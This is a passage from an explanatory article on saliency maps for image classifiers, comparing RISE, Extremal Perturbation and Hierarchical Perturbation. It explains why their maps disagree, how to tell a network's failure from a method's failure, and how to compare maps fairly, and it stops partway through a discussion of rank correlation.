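# Why saliency methods disagree on the same image, and how to tell a model failure from a method failure

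## What a saliency map claims, and what can cause an odd highlight

A saliency map scores each part of an image by its importance to one output of a neural network. Researchers use these maps, usually drawn as heat maps over the original image, to learn what an image classifier relies on. For example, a map might help show whether a network that labels a biopsy slide malignant is responding to the shape of the cells or to a smudge on the slide. Dozens of methods exist, and two methods applied to the same network and image often highlight different places. An odd highlight can come from a fault in the network or in the method, but it can also appear when both are working correctly.

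*Believe The HiPe* (Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2021) introduces Hierarchical Perturbation, or HiPe, and compares it with eight other methods on one photograph that contains a fork. The network (a ResNet-50, a common design of image classifier), the photograph and the class "fork" stay the same throughout. HiPe, Grad-CAM and contrastive excitation backprop highlight the fork. The other six methods do not, including RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) and Extremal Perturbation, which rest on much the same principle as HiPe. The maps therefore seem to contradict each other about which pixels mattered to a single score.

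Cooper and colleagues suspect that RISE and Extremal Perturbation missed the fork because of its small size combined with the two methods' settings. They picked the photograph for its "surprising variation", so it doesn't show how common such disagreements are. Broader comparisons suggest that they are common. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relation. They add that asking which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because the methods define importance differently. However, a map can also be wrong by its own method's definition of importance.

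### Scores, masks and maps

An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and computes a raw number, called a logit, for each class. A logit can be any size, positive or negative. Many networks then convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax, which divides exp(logit) for each class by the sum of exp(logit) over all classes, so the probabilities add up to 1. Networks for photographs with several objects often convert each logit separately instead, so those probabilities need not add up to 1. In *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), a ResNet-50 gave one photograph of two birds a probability of 100% for "bird" and 39% for "person".

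"Class score" can mean the logit or the probability, and the choice can change a map. Suppose a network classifies images as fork, spoon or cup, and gives a photograph the logits 4, 2 and 1, in that order. The softmax probability of "fork" is then 0.84. Now suppose that hiding a piece of the tablecloth raises the spoon logit to 4 and leaves the other two unchanged. The probability of "fork" drops to 0.49, although its logit is still 4. A map built on probabilities would mark the tablecloth as important for "fork", but a map built on logits would not.

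Hiding a piece of tablecloth is harder than it sounds. A convolutional network, the kind to which ResNet-50 belongs, needs a complete grid of pixels and cannot accept a hole. Methods that hide things therefore use a mask, which is a grid of values from 0 (hide) to 1 (keep), together with a fill, which is whatever goes in place of the hidden pixels. With a fixed fill, each pixel of the altered image is

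mask value × original pixel + (1 − mask value) × fill,

so a mask value of 0.5 gives an even blend. RISE dims hidden pixels towards zero, Extremal Perturbation blurs them, and HiPe replaces a hidden region with its own average colour. Black, random colours and random noise are also common. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, find no clear justification for treating any of the usual fills as a true absence.

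A saliency map is specific to one class, as well as to one network and one image. The photograph of the two birds has one map for "bird" and another for "person", and most of the evidence in the "person" map is on the left-hand bird.

The methods fall into three families. Gradient methods calculate how much the class score would change if each pixel changed very slightly, by passing a signal backwards from the output to the image. Several variants, including contrastive excitation backprop, alter the rules for that backward pass. Activation methods use the network's internal responses to the image. *Grad-CAM* (2016), for example, uses the gradients of the class score at the last convolutional layer to draw a coarse map of the regions that matter. Perturbation methods, such as RISE, Extremal Perturbation and HiPe, change parts of the image and record how the class score changes.

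Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, complain that most methods do not start by defining what makes a region important, and that researchers validate the maps only afterwards. Perturbation methods have an advantage here because their maps have a definite meaning from the start. They show how specific changes to the image affected the score. A map is faithful if it correctly shows what the output depends on, as its own method defines dependence.

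### Four causes of an odd highlight

Most people who draw these maps hope to catch one cause of odd highlights, model failure, in which the network relies on evidence it should not use, whether or not its prediction is right. Petsiuk and colleagues give a possible example. A ResNet-50 had also detected a cow in a photograph of several sheep, so they used RISE to map the evidence for "cow". The highlight fell on the one black sheep. They suggest that the training data contained few black sheep, so the network had learned to treat a dark animal of that general shape as a cow.

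The explanation is plausible, but the map cannot confirm it. The photograph shows sheep, so the "cow" prediction is an error whatever the map looks like. The map adds only a location, not a reason for the error. The black sheep differs from its neighbours in colour, but it may also differ in pose, size or lighting, and the highlight doesn't separate these differences. Because RISE builds its map from thousands of partly dimmed copies of the photograph, some of the highlight may also reflect how the network handles dimming. Petsiuk and colleagues hedge their explanation with "potentially" and report no count of black sheep in the training data. To test the explanation, one could make that count, recolour the sheep and rerun the network, and try other photographs of black sheep.

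In a method failure, the map misrepresents what the network relies on, though the network itself may be sound. The best-known example is Guided Backprop, a gradient method that discards negative values during the backward pass. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer. This erases what a network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change a great deal, but the Guided Backprop maps barely changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without a trained network or training data, so a strange highlight in such a map is not a reason to retrain the network.

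Perturbation methods have a subtler problem, the masked-image effect, in which the highlight comes from how the network responds to masked images, which may differ from how it responds to the original. Jain and colleagues blacked out patches of a photograph that a ResNet-50 had correctly labelled "flatworm". The network then labelled it "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on the patches. The label was wrong whether they hid the most important patches, the least important ones or a random selection. A photograph covered in black squares does look a little like a crossword. When they blacked out half of each image across a large set, the network's predictions clustered on a few unrelated classes such as "maze" and "carton". A vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches and can leave some out, either kept the flatworm label or gave a reasonable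 one for what remained.

Suppose that covering a patch of empty background with a black square lowers the "flatworm" score because the square looks like part of a puzzle. The map will then mark that patch as evidence for "flatworm". The map records the drop in score accurately, but the black square caused it, and the network may give that patch no weight at all in the original photograph.

Finally, two maps can differ even though both are faithful. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes images in which a small patch was enough for the network to classify the object, yet removing that patch did not reduce the network's confidence, because the rest of the image also held enough evidence. A method that searches for a region sufficient to keep the score high when everything else is hidden may well highlight the patch, but one that rates regions by how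 much removing them lowers the score will leave it blank.

*One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph of a goldfinch with three distinct regions, each of which is enough on its own for the network to classify the image as a goldfinch with very high confidence. A search for one such region could return any of the three, so two searches might produce quite different maps without either being wrong.

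Several of these causes could be acting at once in the fork photograph. The network may be relying on context, because forks tend to appear on tables. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, trained a ResNet-50 on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and compared its output on pictures of forks with and without a dining table. The average probability of "fork" was 1.78 times as high when a table was present. So a highlight that misses the fork and lands on the table might correctly show what the network used. This evidence is weak, though, because the network differs from the one in the HiPe comparison and the ratio is only a correlation. Photographs of laid tables may show forks more clearly, for example. Reliance on the table also wouldn't explain by itself why three methods highlighted the fork and six did not.

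### Why looking sensible is no test

The obvious shortcut is to trust the maps that highlight the fork, since a person would point to the fork. The pointing game, a benchmark built on this idea, counts a map as a hit if its highest point falls inside the area that a human annotator marked as the object.

Cooper and colleagues use the pointing game but call it "something of a flawed metric". They argue that a network may recognise a fridge partly by the microwave nearby, because the two often appear together. A faithful map for "fridge" would then highlight the microwave. This would look like a mistake to a person, and the pointing game would penalise the map if its strongest highlight were on the microwave. Petsiuk and colleagues make the same objection using a car and the road beneath it.

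The fridge example is hypothetical, but networks do rely on context in this way. In *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) tested an ordinary classifier on the 20 COCO classes that depended most on a companion object. They measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how well a classifier ranks pictures that contain an object above pictures that do not. The classifier scored 66.2 when the usual companion was present and 24.5 when it was absent. It missed, for example, a microwave in a picture with no oven.

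Some of that gap probably comes from how average precision works. It tends to fall when positive examples are scarce, and few pictures show an object without the things that usually appear with it. For skis, Kim and colleagues counted 984 test pictures with a person and 9 without.

Editing the pictures gives firmer evidence, because the rest of the scene stays the same. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, erased single objects from COCO photographs and used a second network to paint in plausible background. A keyboard classifier should give a higher score to a picture with only the keyboard left than to one with only the monitor left. For one photograph, it gave 1.99 to the version with the keyboard and 4.67 to the version with the monitor. Across all classes, errors of this kind occurred in about 34% of cases. The rate was above 90% for the computer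 mouse, even though that classifier had an average precision of 0.88 on ordinary photographs. A network can therefore be accurate on a standard test and still get much of its evidence from the wrong object, and a faithful map of such a network should look odd.

Viewers can also mistake a bad map for a good one. The Guided Backprop maps still traced the animal's outline after the network's weights were randomized, and viewers expect a good explanation to show that outline.

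*Position* (2026), a paper on the stability of explanations, cites a benchmark on chest X-rays in which all seven saliency methods tested did significantly worse than radiologists. That is a good reason not to use the maps to locate disease, but it does not show whether the maps were unfaithful. If the network relied on the wrong part of the X-ray, a faithful map would produce the same poor result.

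It helps to check the possible causes in order, starting with those that don't require a fault in the network. The first step is to give both methods the same network, image, class score and fill, measure how far the maps differ, and consider whether the methods' definitions of importance allow both maps to be right. If the odd highlight is still unexplained, the next step is to vary the random seed, mask size and fill, then check that the method's maps change when the trained weights do and that the method succeeds on networks whose correct explanation is already known. Altering the highlighted region and measuring the class score is worth doing only after these checks, when a change in the score is much easier to interpret.

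## How RISE, Extremal Perturbation and Hierarchical Perturbation make their maps

Perturbation methods differ in how they alter the image and in how they turn the resulting class scores into a map. In the formulas below, x is the image, m is a mask, x[m] is the image after masking, f is the class score and u is a pixel.

The simplest of these methods is sliding-window occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered part of a photograph with a grey square, moved the square across the image in steps, and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, where low values mark the places that matter. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" drop sharply, and the network's top label became "tennis ball". The user must choose the size of the square in advance. For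 their comparison with RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues used a 64-pixel square and moved it 8 pixels at a time, which makes 441 positions on a 224 by 224 image if the square stays inside the image.

### RISE

RISE replaces the moving square with thousands of random masks, each of which hides about half of the image in scattered patches. It defines the importance of a pixel as the average class score over the random masks that leave the pixel visible:

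S(u) = E[ f(x[M]) | M(u) = 1 ]

Here M is a random mask, E means the average over random masks, and the vertical bar means "given that". If u lies on the fork, masks that keep u tend to keep much of the fork too, so the network tends to give those masked images a high "fork" score.

Taken literally, the definition calls for a separate average for every pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues turn it into one sum that serves the whole image. They first write the average as a sum over every possible mask m:

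S(u) = Σ f(x[m]) × P(M = m | M(u) = 1)

By the definition of conditional probability, the second factor equals P(M = m and M(u) = 1) divided by P(M(u) = 1). If m hides u, the numerator is 0, because M cannot equal m and also keep u. If m keeps u, the numerator is just P(M = m). Multiplying P(M = m) by m(u), which is 0 or 1, covers both cases. The denominator is the chance that a random mask keeps u, which for masks of zeros and ones is the same as the average mask value, E[M(u)]. So

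S(u) = (1 / E[M(u)]) × Σ f(x[m]) × m(u) × P(M = m)

The scores f(x[m]) no longer depend on which pixel is in question. The map is therefore a sum of masks, each weighted by the class score of its masked image. There are far too many masks to try them all, so RISE draws N of them at random and uses the sample in place of the full sum:

S(u) ≈ (1 / (N × E[M(u)])) × Σ f(x[Mᵢ]) × Mᵢ(u), for i from 1 to N

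Suppose the left half of an image holds a fork and the right half only tablecloth. The network gives "fork" a score of 0.9 when the left half is visible and 0.1 when it is hidden, regardless of the right half. If RISE keeps or hides each half at random, there are four equally likely masks. The two that keep the fork both score 0.9, so the importance of the left half is 0.9. The two that keep the tablecloth score 0.9 and 0.1, so the importance of the right half is 0.5, even though the tablecloth has no influence on the score. In a RISE map, a pixel without influence gets the average score over all masks, so only differences from that average carry information.

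The masks themselves need some care. If RISE hid each pixel independently, the speckled result could change the score erratically, and a 224 by 224 image would have 2^50,176 possible masks. RISE instead makes each mask in three steps:

1. Fill a 7 by 7 grid with zeros and ones, where each cell has a probability of one half of being 1 (visible).
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly between neighbouring cells. Each cell becomes about 32 pixels wide, with soft edges.
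3. Cut out a 224 by 224 window at a random offset of up to 32 pixels in each direction, so that the borders between cells fall in different places from one mask to the next.

The 7 by 7 grid still allows 2^49 patterns, about 563 trillion, so Petsiuk and colleagues sample 4,000 masks for VGG16, an older image classifier, and 8,000 for ResNet-50. They chose both numbers by experiment.

The derivation assumes that every mask value is 0 or 1, but enlarging the masks softens their edges and leaves many values in between. The formula then gives an average that weights each masked image by how visible the pixel is in it, so the published method's map differs slightly from the definition.

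The colour of the zero fill in RISE depends on when the software applies the mask. Most classifiers expect standardised images, from which the software has already subtracted the dataset's average colour. Cooper and colleagues note that zero in such an image represents that average colour, not black.

The default settings for RISE differ between software libraries. TorchRay, which was released with Extremal Perturbation, follows the published ResNet-50 settings. Facebook Research's *Source code for torchray.attribution.rise* lists these as 8,000 masks, 7 cells per side and a keep probability of 0.5. DEEL's Xplique library uses the same grid and probability but 4,000 masks. DIANNA's *Source code for rise_image* defaults to 1,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid and tunes the keep probability automatically. Euranova's MUPPET library uses 800 masks and a mask probability of 0.1. TorchRay also fixes the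 random seed at 0, so running it twice gives the same map and doesn't show how much the map would change with other random masks.

*Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) replaces the square cells with irregular polygons and rules out masks that hide everything or nothing, since they cannot help locate anything. This rule would almost never apply at the published RISE settings, but it can matter with coarse grids that keep very few or nearly all of their cells.

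### Meaningful Perturbation and its trade-off

Extremal Perturbation searches for a single good mask instead of averaging over random ones. It grew out of an earlier method, Meaningful Perturbation, which Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, presented as two games. The deletion game looks for a small region whose removal makes the class score collapse, by minimising

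f(x[m]) + λ × (hidden area)

The preservation game looks for a small region that is enough to keep the score high, by maximising

f(x[m]) − λ × (kept area)

λ sets how strongly the objective penalizes the mask's area. In both games, a computer starts from some mask and improves it by gradient descent. It repeatedly calculates how a small change in each mask value would affect the objective, then moves all the values a little in the better direction.

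Neural networks respond strangely to some patterns that never occur in photographs, and a search with only this objective tends to find masks that create such patterns instead of hiding the object. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask added structured swirls along the rim of a cup, and the network no longer recognised the picture. In another, the mask should have removed a pole but left it in place and added sharp marks to the sky.

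To constrain the mask, Fong and Vedaldi optimised a coarse version of 28 by 28 values and enlarged it eightfold, penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring values, and shifted the image at random by a few pixels during the search so that the mask could not depend on exact alignment. They tried a constant colour, random noise and blur as fills, and used blur for most of their maps because it creates fewer sharp contrasts. The standard search ran for 300 steps and used the softmax probability as its class score.

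These restraints left the objective with three terms: the score, the area and the roughness of the mask. Fong and colleagues object that the three have no common unit, so nothing determines how heavily area should count against the score. Suppose that keeping 10% of an image gives a score of 0.80 and keeping 20% gives 0.95. If the weight on area, λ, is 1, the preservation game returns the larger region, because 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 is more than 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. If λ is 2, it returns the smaller region, because the values become 0.55 for the larger and 0.60 for the smaller. The network and the photograph are the same in both runs, and neither gives the user a basis for choosing λ.

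*Supplementary Materials for "Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks"* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi) compares the 2017 masks with the new ones side by side. Some of the 2017 masks lie entirely outside the object or break into speckles. However, the old masks explain GoogLeNet and the new ones explain VGG16, so part of the difference could come from the networks.

### Extremal Perturbation

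Extremal Perturbation takes area out of the bargain. The user fixes a fraction a of the image, and the method searches for the mask of exactly that area that gives the highest score:

m_a = the mask m that maximises f(x[m]), among smooth masks that keep a fraction a of the image

It repeats the search for several areas and then picks the smallest one whose mask reaches a target score f₀:

a* = the smallest a for which f(x[m_a]) ≥ f₀

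Fong and colleagues normally set f₀ to the score of the unaltered image. The mask for a* is called "extremal" because no smaller mask should reach the target, but this holds only approximately in practice. They test six areas (5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80%), so a result of 10% means only that the 10% mask reached the target and the 5% mask didn't. Gradient descent can also miss the best mask of a given size.

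The search often reaches its target, the original score, even with most of the picture blurred. In a photograph of a porcupine, the best 15% of the image scored higher by itself than the whole image did. This is possible because the method searches for a high score, and blurring the rest can remove evidence against the class. Across the ImageNet validation images, a standard set of labelled photographs, Fong and colleagues found that larger masks scored at least as high as smaller ones, up to a*, in 98.45% of cases.

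Holding the area fixed during gradient descent is harder than it looks. One could require that the mask values add up to the right total, but a uniformly grey mask would satisfy that rule without selecting anything. Fong and colleagues instead sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with an ideal list r, which contains the right number of zeros followed by the right number of ones. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences:

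R_a(m) = Σ (sorted mask value − matching value in r)²

For an image of five pixels and an area of 40%, r = (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). A mask with the sorted values 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 has a penalty of 0 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.22. A mask with 0.4 everywhere has the right total, 2, but its penalty is 1.2. Any mask with two ones and three zeros has a penalty of 0, wherever the ones are. The penalty therefore pushes the mask's values towards 0 or 1, while the class score determines where the ones go. Gradient descent still works with sorting because the software can send each correction back to the pixel the sorted value came from.

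The search then maximises f(x[m]) − λR_a(m), which uses λ again, but the user no longer balances it against the score. Instead, the user makes λ very large so that the mask has almost exactly the required area. λ starts at 300 and doubles twice during the search.

Extremal Perturbation also avoids the ragged masks that Meaningful Perturbation can produce, without a separate penalty for roughness. The search adjusts a coarse grid of values, and each value becomes a disc that is flat in the middle and fades at the edge. At each pixel, the final mask takes approximately the largest value that any disc has there. Ordinary blurring would average each value with its neighbours and turn an isolated 1 into a faint smudge. Taking the largest value preserves the 1, and the mask still never changes more sharply than the edge of a disc.

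The mask value sets the strength of the blur. A value of 1 leaves a pixel sharp, 0 applies the maximum blur, and 0.5 applies a blur half as wide. This differs slightly from mixing the pixel with a fixed fill. To save time, the TorchRay version (Facebook Research, *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation*) prepares eight copies of the image, from fully blurred to untouched, and interpolates between them. It can also fade pixels to zero instead of blurring them.

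The default, described above, is the preservation version, which searches for a region that is enough on its own to keep the score high. The deletion version minimises f(x[1 − m]), the score when the region inside the mask is blurred and everything else stays sharp. The hybrid version maximises f(x[m]) − f(x[1 − m]), so it searches for a region that supports the class on its own and sharply lowers the score when blurred. The three versions can select different regions of the same image, and a caption that says only "Extremal Perturbation" leaves out which one produced the map.

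In its published settings, Extremal Perturbation starts from a mask that keeps the whole image and runs 1,600 optimization steps for each mask area. Six areas therefore take 9,600 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through the network. It uses the logit as the class score, whereas Meaningful Perturbation used the probability.

Extremal Perturbation's search produces a nearly black-and-white mask that doesn't rank the pixels inside it. To get a heat map, Fong and colleagues ran the search for four small mask areas (2.5, 5, 10 and 20% of the image for one set of photographs), added the masks together and blurred the sum. Pixels in all four masks get the highest values.

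The sum is easiest to read when each mask lies inside the next larger one, but the original method doesn't ensure this because it searches for each area's mask separately. In *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, Byra and Skibbe (2025) show masks that jump from one part of an image to another as the area grows. They train a small neural network to compute the mask value from a pixel's position and the desired area, so the mask changes gradually with the area. This removes the jumps, but the result still depends on the starting point. On some images, retraining the network from different random weights produced a mask that did not overlap with the first.

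*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) solves the same problem by optimising masks of several sizes together, forcing each to lie inside the next larger one, and averaging them to make the final map. The procedure is designed to test what kinds of mask score well when the search uses only the network's output.

*Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) describes the most restrictive variant, which replaces the grid of mask values with a single closed outline. A centre point and a short sum of waves define the outline, with the sum giving its distance from the centre in each direction. The result is always one connected region without holes, and the search has far fewer numbers to adjust. Karimzadeh and colleagues report that the method captures elongated objects poorly, so it would not suit an image of a fork.

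Extremal Contours also has a different target. It compares the network's internal summary of the original image with its summaries of the preserved and deleted versions, and its objective doesn't include the class score. The contour therefore shows which part of the image preserves that summary. If it differs from an Extremal Perturbation mask for "fork", the two methods may have explained different outputs.

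### Which methods need access to the network

Researchers often group RISE and Extremal Perturbation together as "black-box" or "model-agnostic" methods. Cooper and colleagues define model-agnostic methods as those that need only the model's input and output, and list Extremal Perturbation among them. Sakowicz also classes it as black-box, and *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists it among methods that work on any black-box model.

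The label fits RISE but not Extremal Perturbation. At every step, Extremal Perturbation runs the network on the masked image, then backpropagates through it to find how each mask value should change. This requires access to the network's weights, and the network must be differentiable throughout. RISE, occlusion and HiPe would therefore work on a commercial image classifier that returns only probabilities over the internet, but the published form of Extremal Perturbation would not.

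The confusion probably goes back to the 2017 paper, in which Fong and Vedaldi call Meaningful Perturbation model-agnostic, apparently because it doesn't depend on any particular layers or network design. But they also say it gets its information from the network by "computing its gradient". A year later, Petsiuk and colleagues correctly classified it among the methods that need access to the network's internals.

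Extremal Perturbation uses the gradient only to search for a mask, so grouping it with the gradient methods would also be misleading. In those methods, the map is the gradient itself or some modification of it. Once Extremal Perturbation has produced a mask, a user can apply it to the image, run the network once and read the score without calculating any gradient. The gradient can still affect the result by leading the search to a poor mask when a better one exists.

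Gu and colleagues show that a search for a fixed-size region does not need gradients. Their method, TRACE, divides the image into small regions, typically 64, and draws random masks that each keep exactly k of them. It scores each masked image by running the network on it, keeps the best masks, and makes the regions in them more likely to appear in the next round. After several rounds it returns the best mask it has tried. TRACE solves much the same problem as the preservation version of Extremal Perturbation, but it needs only the network's outputs. Because it selects whole regions, it cannot draw a boundary finer than the initial division of the image.

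### Hierarchical Perturbation

Like occlusion, Hierarchical Perturbation (HiPe) hides one block at a time, but the user doesn't have to choose the block size. HiPe starts with large blocks and moves to smaller ones only where hiding a large block lowered the score.

In HiPe's first grid, the number of cells along each side is the base-2 logarithm of the image's shorter side in pixels, rounded up. A 224 by 224 image therefore has 8 cells per side, each 28 pixels wide. HiPe hides blocks of 2 by 2 cells, moving one cell at a time, so neighbouring blocks overlap by half and an object on the border between two cells still falls inside some block. If the blocks stay within the image, the first round hides 49 of them in turn.

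For each block, HiPe replaces all the pixels with the block's own average colour and runs the network. It then updates the map s, which starts at zero everywhere:

s(u) ← s(u) + max(0, f(x) − f(x[m])), for every pixel u in the hidden block

If hiding a block of the image lowers the class score, Hierarchical Perturbation (HiPe) adds the drop to every pixel in the block. It adds nothing when the score rises, so a HiPe map cannot show evidence against a class.

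HiPe then calculates a threshold halfway between the lowest and highest values in the map:

threshold = min(s) + (max(s) − min(s)) / 2

HiPe halves the cell width and repeats the procedure, but only for blocks that contain at least one value at or above the threshold. If the map runs from 0 to 0.6 after the first round, the threshold is the midpoint, 0.3, and a block whose highest value is 0.25 keeps its coarse score. Cooper and colleagues chose the midpoint over the mean because one very high value raises the midpoint sharply, which lets the search narrow quickly to a small object. But a strong response in one place can also stop HiPe from examining a weaker one in detail, leaving the weaker region as a faint, coarse block.

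The search ends when no block passes the threshold, or when the next grid would have cells less than 4 pixels wide. For a 224 by 224 image, the cells are 28, 14 and then 7 pixels wide. Even if every block passed, the search would take 49 + 225 + 961 = 1,235 masked images, less than a sixth of the 8,000 that RISE uses for a ResNet-50. The threshold usually removes many of the 1,235.

Each value in the HiPe map is the sum of the score drops from several overlapping blocks, often of different sizes, so a value of 0.8 does not mean that hiding that pixel lowers the score by 0.8. More blocks cover the regions that HiPe examines more closely, so more drops can add up there. Part of the contrast between the bright, detailed areas and the rest therefore comes from the procedure.

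The average-colour fill also affects the map. Replacing a block of plain tablecloth with its own average colour hardly changes it, whereas filling it with zeros might turn it into a conspicuous dark patch. Cooper and colleagues chose the local average because it did marginally better in their tests than zero or blur, but HiPe works with other fills too. Unlike RISE and Extremal Perturbation, HiPe doesn't smooth the edges of its blocks. It uses no randomness, so the same network and image should always give the same map.

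### The three methods side by side

Cooper and colleagues timed all three methods on an NVIDIA RTX 2060 graphics card, using 1,000 random images from each of two photograph collections and one random class per image. HiPe took just under a second per map, RISE about 24 to 26 seconds and Extremal Perturbation about 53 seconds. The ranking reflects how much computation each method does, but the exact ratios depend on the settings. For example, halving the number of RISE masks would roughly halve its time but make the map noisier.

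Timing one class per image also favours HiPe. The masks in RISE do not depend on the class, and each run of the network produces scores for all classes, so RISE can make a map for every class from the same 8,000 runs. HiPe and Extremal Perturbation choose their masks according to the score of one class and must start again for each new class. At the reported speeds, RISE and HiPe would take about the same time at around 25 classes per image.

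| | RISE | Extremal Perturbation | HiPe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it computes | Average class score when a pixel is visible | Mask of a fixed area with the highest class score (preservation version) | Total drop in class score from hiding blocks that contain a pixel |
| Access needed | Outputs only | Outputs and gradients | Outputs only |
| Usual fill | Zero | Blur | Average colour of the hidden block |
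| What sets the scale | Size of the random grid, usually 7 by 7 | Chosen areas and the smoothness of the mask | Blocks that shrink where the score drops most |
| Randomness | Random masks | No random masks; fixed starting mask | None |
| Form of output | Smooth heat map | Nearly black-and-white mask, or a blurred sum of several | Blocky heat map, with finer detail in high-scoring areas |
| Time per image in the HiPe paper | 23.6 to 25.9 seconds | 53.4 to 53.5 seconds | 0.94 to 0.95 seconds |

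## Making the comparison fair and measuring how far two maps differ

RISE, Extremal Perturbation and HiPe define importance differently, and their usual settings also differ. They hide pixels with three different fills and work at different scales, and RISE normally uses probabilities while Extremal Perturbation uses logits. If their maps of the fork photograph differ, any of these choices could be the reason.

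### What to hold equal

Before comparing two maps, it is worth going through this list:

1. Use the same network with the same weights. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), Grad-CAM maps of the same image correlated only moderately between network architectures, and much less than between variants of one architecture.
2. Use the same preprocessing, which includes resizing, cropping and colour standardisation. A small difference in the crop shifts every highlight.
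3. Name the target class explicitly. Software that defaults to the top prediction may explain "fork" in one run and "spoon" in the next.
4. Use the same class score. Grad-CAM, for example, starts from the score before the softmax, as Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, set out.
5. Use the same fill.
6. Compare the maps at the same resolution and in the same units, such as pixels, patches or larger segments.
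7. Treat the finished maps alike. Taking absolute values, clipping, smoothing and colour scaling can all change which areas stand out.

Running both programs on the unaltered image and comparing the scores they compute quickly catches most mistakes in the network, preprocessing, class and class score. If the scores differ by more than rounding error, the two maps explain different computations.

Matching the fill usually means running at least one method outside its published settings. A zero fill works with all three methods. The default maps are worth keeping as well, because if two maps differ at the default settings but agree once they share a fill, the fill caused the disagreement.

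Software smoothly enlarges coarse maps to the size of the image, so their resolution is easy to overlook. Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, warns that maps from a 14 by 14 grid of patches can look more precise than the evidence behind them. In a 224 by 224 image, a RISE cell is about 32 pixels wide and the smallest HiPe cell is 7 pixels wide. A pixel-by-pixel comparison would penalise RISE for lacking detail it cannot show. Averaging both maps over 32 by 32 pixel squares first gives 49 values per map and a fairer comparison.

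### How colour scaling makes a flat map look decisive

Most software stretches each map separately before colouring it:

displayed value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Min-max scaling sets the highest pixel in every map to 1 and the lowest to 0. Suppose the RISE map of one photograph runs from 0.10 to 0.90 and that of another from 0.500 to 0.504. After scaling, both have a bright red peak, although in the second photograph the average class score barely depended on which pixel was visible. RISE is prone to this problem because it gives a pixel without influence the average score over all masks, not zero.

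Clipping the extremes doesn't solve the problem. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) scale their example heat maps between the 1st and 99.5th percentiles, so the top 0.5% of pixels get the strongest colour even if their values are barely higher than the rest. They also measured how concentrated each map was on the chest, with 1 meaning no more concentrated than an evenly spread map. Grad-CAM's median for a vision transformer was between 0.98 and 1.21. They describe these maps as close to uniform, but percentile scaling would give even maps like these vivid spots.

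Printing the minimum and maximum beside each map exposes the problem. A single colour scale also helps when all the maps come from one method, but it doesn't work across methods, because a RISE value is an average score and a HiPe value is a sum of score drops. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who use explanation methods, 24 of whom said that importance values from different methods are not directly comparable. Instead, they mostly compared which features came top and in what order.

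### Comparing a mask with a heat map

Extremal Perturbation produces nearly black-and-white masks, but Fong and colleagues' blurred sum of several masks can be compared with a graded RISE map. If the largest mask keeps 20% of the image and the smaller ones lie inside it, the other 80% has a sum of zero before the blur. Blurring then ranks those pixels by their distance from the masks rather than by their importance. A rank correlation over the whole image would give these pixels most of the weight, so it is better to compare only the top 20% of pixels or fewer.

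The alternative is to cut the RISE map to the area of a single mask. A 10% mask of a 224 by 224 image keeps about 5,018 pixels, which can be compared with the 5,018 highest-valued pixels in the RISE map. Because the mask has soft edges, it is safest to count its pixels above 0.5 and take the same number from RISE. The cut discards the ranking of pixels inside the region, and it returns 10% of the image even when the RISE map is almost flat.

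Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*, faced the same problem with LIME, which hides random segments of an image and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. They kept the six most important segments, counted their pixels, and took the same number of top pixels from RISE and SHAP. SHAP estimates how much each segment contributes on average as segments are added in different orders.

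### Measuring similarity

Suppose two maps score five equally large regions of the fork photograph:

| | Tines | Handle | Plate | Cloth | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Map B | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Map A puts the fork first and map B puts the plate and cloth first.

Spearman rank correlation compares only the order of the regions, and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. If no values are tied,

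ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of regions and d is the difference between a region's two ranks. Four regions move by two places and the wall stays last, so Σd² = 16 and ρ = 1 − 96/120 = 0.2. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) tests four ways to measure the distance between maps and settles on 1 − |ρ|. The absolute value is risky here, because it treats a completely reversed order as perfect agreement.

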